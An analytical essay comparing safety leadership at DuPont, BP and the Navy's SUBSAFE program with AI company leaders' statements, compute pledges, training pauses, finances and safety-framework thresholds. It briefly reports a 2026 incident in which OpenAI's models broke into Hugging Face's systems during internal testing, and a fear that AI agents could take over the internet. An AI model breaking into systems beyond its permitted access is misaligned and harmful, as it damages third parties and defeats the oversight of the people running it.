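Few companies had a better reputation for safety than DuPont. In a statement to the US Senate, DuPont said that it was recognized as one of the safest companies in the world, and that its workplace safety record in the 1920s was better than the American industrial average for 2004. It had been selling its safety methods to other companies since 1968. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, a congressional committee looked for organizations that NASA might copy. The committee heard from DuPont's safety director and Sullivan at the same hearing, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. Paul Tebo, who had overseen DuPont's safety program, later sat on the Baker Panel. In 2013 the National Safety Council gave the company an award for excellence in safety.

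On November 15, 2014, about 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, escaped at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. It killed three operators and a shift supervisor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) traces the release to a flawed design and missing safeguards.

A solid plug had blocked the pipe that fed methyl mercaptan to the process, and workers had been trying to clear it. Nobody noticed when the plug gave way and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into a waste gas vent, raising the pressure there. Liquid often collected in that vent because DuPont had never fully fixed a design fault in an incinerator project from 2011, and operators had daily instructions to drain it inside the building. That night they assumed the usual liquid buildup had caused the high pressure and went to drain the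 vent.

The gas detectors sounded only at 25 parts per million, above the legal exposure ceiling of 10. The building had no lights or sirens to warn people inside. Operators were used to confirming leaks by smell. Both rooftop ventilation fans were out of order, and an "urgent" repair request for one of them was nearly a month old. The release was so large that working fans probably would not have saved the four workers.

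DuPont's mechanisms included written procedures, surveys, audits and a bonus plan, but the survey and the bonus plan dealt only with personal safety. DuPont's consulting arm had written process safety questions for the survey, but DuPont chose not to use them at its own plants. In 2014, each reported injury cut the bonus of everyone in a group of employees by 5 percent, up to a total of 50 percent. A gas alarm set too high would not affect the bonus, but if 100 workers were each due $2,000, one reported injury would reduce the group's total by $10,000.

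The audits covered process safety but did not test whether the safeguards worked. In 2007 an outside auditor approved the gas detection system because it was installed, without checking whether its alarm level would protect anyone. Plant staff did the next six audits of this kind themselves. About five years before the deaths, DuPont's auditors raised a concern about the building's ventilation, which the plant never resolved.

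Employees had noticed a decline. In comments on a 2012 survey, one supervisor wrote that managers had said and shown that safety ranked far above production, but that some employees still believed the opposite. An operator wrote that some supervisors ignored it when a worker put production first. Four months before the release, a supervisor told a consultant, whom DuPont had hired to raise production, that the plant now worked on incidents mainly "to keep the number down".

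DuPont thus made the same mistake as BP nine years after Texas City, although people at La Porte knew about the findings from that accident. In the preceding five years, DuPont had also had fatal process accidents at two other plants, in West Virginia and New York. Nothing in this record shows that DuPont's executives were insincere. According to a U.S. Chemical Safety Board press release, La Porte was once a leader in designing hazards out of its processes, after a 1984 gas leak at another company's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

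### The case that only mechanisms matter

A chief executive's belief in safety affects a refinery only if it changes what other people do, and it can do that only through money, performance measures, instructions or permissions. Two leaders who approve the same budget, the same pay plan and the same authority to stop work will run equally safe plants, regardless of how sincere each of them is.

Texas City supports this view. If an indifferent manager had held Parus's job in 2005, the tower would probably have overflowed on the same morning with the same single operator at the controls. At La Porte, a detector set to 25 parts per million would not have sounded at 10, however concerned people at headquarters were. SUBSAFE also supports this view, since the Navy gets its submarines checked whether or not the program manager cares about safety.

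Sincerity matters when the budget, the pay plan and the authority to stop work are not already in place, because a leader who cares about safety has more reason to establish them. Alcoa had no rule about reporting injuries within 24 hours until O'Neill made one. Parus's concern did not prevent the 15 deaths, but it led to the survey and to the restoration of part of the budget. An indifferent manager would have had little reason to attempt either.

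### The case that belief builds mechanisms

Executives can reverse most of the safety mechanisms they create inside a company. Budgets lapse every year, and BP dropped process safety action items from its Texas City bonus in 2003 without breaking any law. Mechanisms are also most vulnerable to cuts when they work, because the expense is visible but the accidents they prevent are not. The Baker Panel warned that in a long period without accidents, "People can forget to be afraid." On this view, a leader's belief in safety matters most in the years without accidents, when safety funding depends on it.

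A leader who believes in safety also looks for what the existing rules miss. O'Neill rejected an injury rate that satisfied his managers, his industry and, presumably, his regulators. In 2003 Sullivan told Congress about 40 years of success, but he also said he was worried that staff cuts might soon leave the Navy unable to check its submarines properly. A certification procedure does not produce such a warning unless somebody cares enough to give it.

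SUBSAFE's origin is a problem for this argument, because the Navy built the program after 129 people had died. A disaster can supply the motive that a leader lacked, and so can a regulator, an insurer or an executive's fear of losing a pension. DuPont is a bigger problem. The company was sincerely committed to preventing injuries for generations and built elaborate mechanisms, but at La Porte they were aimed at the wrong hazard. The argument therefore holds only for leaders who also understand what could kill their workers.

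### How visible belief can do harm

A leader who plainly cares about safety may make others less vigilant. Directors who trust the chief executive ask fewer questions, and regulators send their inspectors elsewhere. The leader may also take the strength of their own concern as evidence that the company is safe. If so, a sincere leader without safety mechanisms in place could be more dangerous than an obvious cynic, whom people watch more closely.

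In March 2005, after BP's refining executives had heard the survey's findings, Parus told supervisors at Texas City that those executives had "high praise" for the site's "Safety Culture response efforts". Parus's candor should have alarmed the executives, but they seem to have taken it as a sign of progress. DuPont won its safety award the year before the deaths at La Porte. After NASA briefed investigators of the *Columbia* accident on its safety culture, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that the agency's views "did not reflect reality".

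None of this proves that the overseers would have acted if the leaders had seemed indifferent. Federal inspectors did not believe Don Blankenship's mines were safe, and 29 miners still died. Alcoa and the Navy also show that leaders can express concern without reassuring people. O'Neill told his managers that a good record was inadequate, and the Navy plays its staff the sound of a hull collapsing. The harmful belief is that the company is already safe, and a leader can hold it while sincerely believing that safety comes first.

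### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will fail whatever their leaders want. He began from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and identified two dangerous properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't readily see. In a system with tight coupling, one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Where a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

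More safety devices may not help, since each one adds complexity. Better management may not help either, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow thought no organization could provide both. A sincere leader's most important decision would then be whether to operate the system at all. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but he thought society could tolerate and improve chemical plants and mines.

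Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organizations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and duty to halt flights on seeing a danger. The crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work but defers to whoever knows most when trouble starts, a combination Perrow thought impossible. Such organizations also train constantly, pay for overlapping checks and treat small errors as warnings. Leaders matter a good deal in this account because they have to keep funding checks that look redundant.

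Perrow's defenders answer that carriers may be less complex than nuclear plants, and that few companies can practice their most dangerous task every day at public expense. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had gone off by accident, but he found many close calls and officials who had reasons to play them down, and he thought the record fitted Perrow's theory better. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow's theory allows for long periods without an accident, and the Berkeley researchers can say that any organization that fails was not highly reliable.

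The loss of the *Thresher* looks like one of Perrow's accidents, since a leaking joint led to a reactor shutdown just as ice was disabling the means of escape. So does the release at La Porte, where clearing one pipe raised the pressure in another and the operators mistook the rise for a familiar problem. Yet both began with fixable defects, and SUBSAFE's record suggests that fixing such defects does much to prevent such accidents. Texas City and Upper Big Branch support Perrow less, because ordinary precautions were missing at both. The Berkeley group's ideas had reached Texas City. When the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers about the site's losses in August 2004, the presentation also covered "mindfulness" and "preoccupation with failure", two terms from high-reliability research. The managers learned the terms, but the presentation could not give them the staff or authority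 that a carrier crew has.

### What a costly signal looks like

Whether an act works as a costly signal depends on its cost and its return. Suppose the act costs the company C and brings a reward R, such as a better reputation or fewer inspections, and the leader values the safety gained at S. The leader will act if R + S is greater than C. The act reveals sincerity only when C is low enough for a leader with a high S to act but too high for one with a low S.

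Suppose that closing a section of the mine to rebuild its ventilation, as in the earlier example, costs $10 million. An owner who cares about the miners values the added safety at $8 million, while an indifferent owner, who counts only the avoided fines, values it at $1 million.

| Reward for closing the section | Total value to the caring owner | Total value to the indifferent owner | Who closes it at a cost of $10 million? |
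|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9 million | $2 million | Neither |
| $4 million | $12 million | $5 million | Only the caring owner |
| $9.5 million | $17.5 million | $10.5 million | Both |

The last row shows why publicity makes a safety measure weaker evidence that an owner cares about safety: an owner who does not care may adopt it for the praise. Inaction, as in the first row, does not prove indifference, because even an owner who cares will refuse some expenses.

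By this test, DuPont's reputation was a weak signal, because the company sold safety advice and looking safe brought in business. O'Neill's record is more mixed. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* reports that when Alcoa's lawyers warned that publishing the names of injured employees would invite lawsuits, O'Neill pledged to pay any damages himself. Nobody sued in 13 years, so the pledge cost him nothing, and its worth as a signal depends on whether he expected lawsuits when he made it. Alcoa lost a senior manager when O'Neill dismissed the executive in Mexico, but he did so after a nun had raised the matter in front of shareholders. The campaign for zero injuries seems to have lowered production costs, so an executive who foresaw the savings might have run it for profit alone. The best evidence of O'Neill's sincerity is that he demanded a lower injury rate in 1987, when nobody was pressing him to or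 knew whether it would be profitable.

Parus took a personal risk when he told supervisors that his refinery was unsafe and argued with the executives who controlled his career. This is fair evidence that he was sincere, but his case also shows that a leader's sincerity is weak evidence that a plant is safe.

Designers and senior managers from the Navy and the shipyards routinely go to sea aboard each submarine for its trials. Seventeen of the dead on the *Thresher* were civilians. The practice signals a commitment to safety, and it also gives anyone aboard who has doubts about a weld a strong reason to mention them before the submarine dives.

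A chief executive can send a comparable signal by giving the authority to stop work to someone he or she can't overrule or dismiss. A leader who expects to put output first would rarely agree to this, because that person would use the authority when stopping cost the most.

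## AI company leaders: stated fears, money and schedules

The heads of several AI companies have said publicly that the technology they sell could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, whereas oil executives seldom volunteer that a refinery may explode. The AI company heads have also said how large they think the hazard is, which makes it easier to compare their words with their budgets and schedules.

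Five American companies matter most here. They compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. The fifth is Meta, which owns Facebook.

### What the leaders have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, two co-founders of xAI also signed.

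Altman's warnings have since weakened and grown stronger again. In 2023 he asked senators for federal licensing of AI. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, and wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". By September 2026 he was warning that humans could lose control of AI, or that one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he made a more specific commitment, saying that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible safety case, a reasoned argument that people can monitor and control the model.

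Amodei has been more consistent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called powerful AI a test of "who we are as a species". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident that July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Also in September, he told an interviewer that "for too long the industry lied", which CBS News quoted in its headline *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*.

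Hassabis told a summit in Dublin in October that the year's hacking incidents were "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought current systems were too weak to do major damage but expected larger incidents within a year or two if security did not improve. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced him as head of the laboratory in August, when Hassabis became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has sounded less worried, saying at a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. Pichai outranks Hassabis, so Hassabis's warnings are weak evidence of what Google will do.

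Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. He incorporated xAI in March 2023 and later that month signed an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Scribner lists him among the chief executives who wanted a slowdown in September 2026. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes the call as spreading among company leaders.

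Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has promised the least. In a 2024 interview he described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk and said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company controlling a very strong AI. In a public letter in July 2025 he acknowledged that superhuman AI would raise new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away. Comparing words with deeds favors an executive who says little, because he has fewer promises to break, so judging all five companies by their resources and schedules is fairer.

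Agreement among the leaders has not always led to action. That September, King Charles gathered AI executives in Scotland to discuss existential dangers, but *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody made a commitment.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then and gave it four years to do the work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

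Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

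Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to help it reach its safety goals. This could work well, since engineers who build a model may learn more from a safety researcher working beside them than from one in a separate department. But it also removed the only group whose resources outsiders could compare with the pledge.

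The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not a fifth of whatever it might have later. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing has tripled each year. If its capacity grew at the same rate from 100 units in 2023, it would have 2,700 units three years later. OpenAI could then have kept its promise by devoting 20 units, or about 0.7 percent of its computing power, to the problem.

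No one outside the project checks the records for a pledge of this kind, as someone does for a submarine program's budget. Leike knew whether his team had the chips, but he could only ask for them. When he failed to get them, his remaining option was to leave and say so.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training and shifted resources toward safety in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. By November it was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The monitoring covers every internal use in which a model can operate tools. These changes came after an accident, as many of BP's did, but they address the hazard the accident exposed.

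### How much goes to safety

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development that AI itself carried out used about 12 percent.

The 6 percent is a share of research computing, which excludes the computing power Anthropic uses to serve customers. You puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the $10 billion went to research, safety work would have received about $300 million that quarter, almost three times the whole company's average quarterly spending on computing in 2023.

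Whether $300 million or 6 percent is the better measure depends on the hazard. The cost of studying one model may not rise much as competitors build more models, in which case the dollar amount matters more. But if every gain in capability creates new ways for a model to do harm, safety research has to keep up with the work funded by the other 94 percent, and the percentage matters more. Amodei's position is closer to the second view, because he wants to slow capabilities until risk prevention can catch up.

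Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its total effort. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports this caveat and Anthropic's measurement that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The next month, Amodei wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic was by then well into that process, according to its own figures.

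In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated to slow down. It thus treats its current allocation as partly a response to competitors. That is candid, but a refinery manager could also describe a maintenance budget as partly a response to competitors.

One company's estimate for one week can't show whether Anthropic does more for safety than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. A fair comparison would need the same measure from each company, over the same weeks and with the same definition of safety, and an outsider would have to be able to check it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, concedes something similar in her foreword to the company's report on its public benefit (Anthropic, 2026), writing that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

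The hardest part of measuring safety spending is defining it. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and also makes it a better product. An article in Fortune (January 2026) noted that Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe had made its models more reliable and controllable, which helped it win large corporate customers. Suppose a company with 1,000 research chips uses 60 to study whether models deceive people and 100 to make its chatbot follow instructions reliably. It can truthfully report that safety takes up 6 percent or 16 percent of its research computing, depending on whether it counts the chatbot work.

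Staff counts also depend on what counts as safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work). He thought about 16 were left. His count left out some people who tested products or blocked misuse, whom OpenAI could reasonably call safety staff.

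Like maintenance spending at Texas City, an AI company's safety spending could rise because the company has more incidents to clean up. A useful breakdown of that spending would separate research on controlling future models, testing of current models, and work the company would do anyway to please customers.

### Testing time, pauses and withdrawals

Time is easier to define than safety spending. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation can shorten a test, but it is less helpful for discovering dangers that nobody has thought of yet. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities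 were discovered only two months into testing.

Companies have also paused training and held models back. To judge whether this shows commitment, it helps to know who made the decision and what the company gave up.

| Action | Who decided | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its first Claude model, 2022 | The company | The chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT |
| Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models, June 12 to July 1, 2026 | The US government | 19 days without those models on sale |
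| OpenAI limits the initial release of GPT-5.6, 2026 | The company, at the government's request | Some early customers |
| OpenAI pauses one kind of training, August 2026 | The company, after the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI suspends its largest planned training run, August 2026 | The company, after the same incident | A delay of unstated length |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack material from training, October 2026 | The company | 9.5 points on a hacking test |
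| Anthropic delays using new models for some research, November 2026 | The company | 14 days for each frontier model |

Anthropic provides the longest-standing example of voluntary restraint. Time magazine reported in 2024 that the company had finished training a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up the lead in a new market, though no regulator had asked it to wait. The decision is good evidence of what the company's leaders wanted in 2022, when they had far less money at stake.

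The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take down the two models in June 2026, according to an October article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. The withdrawal is therefore no evidence of restraint. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because the company agreed to a government request, and a company that expects an order may agree to a request for its own convenience.

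In August, OpenAI voluntarily stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its test environments. Smaller training runs continued. The pause followed an embarrassing incident that, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), had caught the company's officials unaware. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* also attributes the pause to tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "critical".

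Astra was on sale by September 15. Two weeks may have been enough to repair the test environments. A pause that ends with the product released within a month is a much smaller sacrifice than Altman's words to Fortune would require if a safety case failed, though he could cite it as proof that he will stop when it matters. The suspended training run would be a better test of his commitment, depending on how long OpenAI waited and what evidence it required before restarting.

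Moonshot, a Chinese company, accepted a measurable loss of performance. The Next Web reported in October that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model far better at hacking than the one before. It then published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing knowledge back in. Moonshot still made a real sacrifice, because customers who want a model for legitimate security work have a reason to choose another.

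In November Anthropic adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) regards this as a feeble step. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometers an hour instead of 90, and now thinks 85 would be more accurate than 50. If the most dangerous models were six generations away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a first small step. Its value would lie mostly in showing that a company can keep such a rule and in making a longer wait easier to adopt.

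Other companies' delays may have nothing to do with safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Google DeepMind's models were late before the laboratory was reorganized. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025 because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Neither delay is evidence of restraint unless the company held the model back because of a danger.

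New releases continued after the September calls for a slowdown. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. That month Musk said xAI's next major model, Grok 5, would overtake one of Anthropic's within two or three months, the International Business Times reported. Amodei can answer that he never proposed to halt training or progress, only to allow enough time for safeguards and outside checks. A new release is compatible with his essay on that reading, but it is difficult to say what kind of release would be incompatible with it.

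### What the leaders stand to gain

Amodei wrote in January that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. He thought the prize was so great that civilization would find it very hard to restrain AI at all, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling this "the trap".

His own company illustrates the problem. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. The company also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments are due over many years and revenue is growing, so Anthropic may well be able to afford them. But growth had slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in a single quarter, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million.

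These commitments could make a long pause in training expensive. A company that stops training can still sell its existing models, so a few weeks' delay need not reduce its income much. But during a year's delay, customers could move to a competitor's better model while the company still had to pay for data centers. Anthropic has in effect promised its suppliers that it will keep growing. Amodei could not cancel $895 billion in commitments as easily as BP's chief executive could have withdrawn the cost target he had set for his managers.

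OpenAI is under a different kind of pressure because it needs investors to believe in its next model. According to The Next Web, it took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Fortune reported in December that its annualized revenue had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could afford a long pause more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, Google's Pichai was the one who worried about missing out.

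Personal wealth matters too. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. A founder with a hypothetical $10 billion stake would keep $2 billion, and a 10 percent rise in the share price would add $200 million to that. The pledge reduces the personal reward but does not remove it, and a founder who wants to give generously also has reason to hope for a high price. Altman told senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Musk and Zuckerberg hold large stakes in SpaceX and Meta.

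Now that Anthropic is going public, analysts will forecast its earnings every quarter, and Caskey and Ozel linked the pressure to meet such forecasts to injuries. An AI company would face a similar temptation to shorten a testing period to meet a forecast, though it is unknown whether one would do so.

Companies can also have financial reasons to favor safety. Corporate customers pay for models they can control, and a company whose model caused a disaster might not survive it. But owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay for less than a fifth of it, and no payment would make up for the deaths that Amodei and Altman have warned about. A purely selfish owner would therefore spend too little on prevention, even with perfect foresight.

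Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts customers and recruits, so, as at DuPont, its attention to safety is weaker evidence of sincerity. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment gives it license to favor its business aggressively. On this account, sincerity makes the problem worse, because managers who are sure that the world is safer with their company in the lead can regard almost any competitive move as a contribution to safety.

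In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with doing admirable things at substantial cost, but says that at other times it is deeply disappointing. One of his complaints was about a leaked draft of an AI law that Anthropic had written, which would have overridden a good deal of state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

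### The argument from competition

Critics ask why the leaders build AI at all if they believe their own warnings. Amodei (2026) gives the fullest answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of dice, so it matters who the developers are. He says a careful company at the frontier can invent and publish safeguards, and its example puts pressure on the others.

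Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

He also thinks safety research needs access to the best models. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use because the models of the time could not deceive anyone in a significant way or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two would now be valuable.

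The last part of the defense is that one company stopping alone would achieve nothing. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped a promise to pause dangerous development. It argued in a policy document, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Altman makes a related case for common standards among AI companies and cooperation between the United States and China.

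The argument has some force. A refinery can shut down without making other refineries more dangerous, but an AI company that stops may lose its customers, staff and influence to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is a small example, since chatbots reached the market anyway.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20 percent without the careful company, and that its example reduces this by a quarter, to 15 percent. If the faster race then raises the risk by a fifth, to 18 percent, the company has still done more good than harm, but if the race raises it by half, to 22.5 percent, the company has made the world less safe. The two effects cancel if the race raises the risk by a third. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people best placed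 to estimate them work at companies that have a stake in the answer.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), induces others to race too. He considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can influence its competitors from second place, which, if true, means a company can be careful without being first.

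Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown in one country can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

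Much of the dispute thus depends on two questions of fact: how long it will take to learn to control superhuman AI, and whether China would agree to slow down. If a year or two is enough, Amodei's plan might work with little help from China. If it takes a decade, a company that leads by a few months gains almost nothing by being more careful during those months.

Another problem with the argument is that every company can say it would stop if the others did, and if all of them say so, none stops. A leader who dreads the race can make this claim as easily as one who enjoys it. They differ in whether they will accept rules that bind their own company as well as its competitors. Amodei's second essay proposes such rules, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and he has adopted a few early versions without waiting for a law. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came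 to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he names no test result or incident that would oblige him to reach that conclusion.

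## What could bind AI company leaders to their words

An AI company could use its safety framework to name in advance the test result that would make it stop. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists eight companies that have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

### Thresholds

In its framework, a company names a dangerous capability, such as giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It also lists the safeguards a model needs above that threshold, such as tighter security against theft and programs that block dangerous requests. Staff test new models for the capability. If a model crosses the threshold, the company is supposed to have the safeguards working before it sells the model or, under some frameworks, before it trains the model further.

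The company's own leaders choose the threshold, employ the people who run the tests, judge the results and can rewrite the framework.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR read a private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below a doubling. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was more than double.

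METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which covers a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its shares were nine days from trading and misleading investors is illegal, so its lawyers may have been thinking about securities law as much as about the framework.

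Measurement alone could hardly have settled the matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation showed Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence was compatible with both answers, so the outcome depended on who made the decision, which was Anthropic.

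Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will use this discretion to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed. He would rather companies honored thresholds even in cases that seem not to count, since a commitment means little otherwise.

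AI companies have loosened their safety frameworks before. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause dangerous development, also because of competitors. BP was similarly free to change its own rules when it dropped safety action items from the Texas City bonus.

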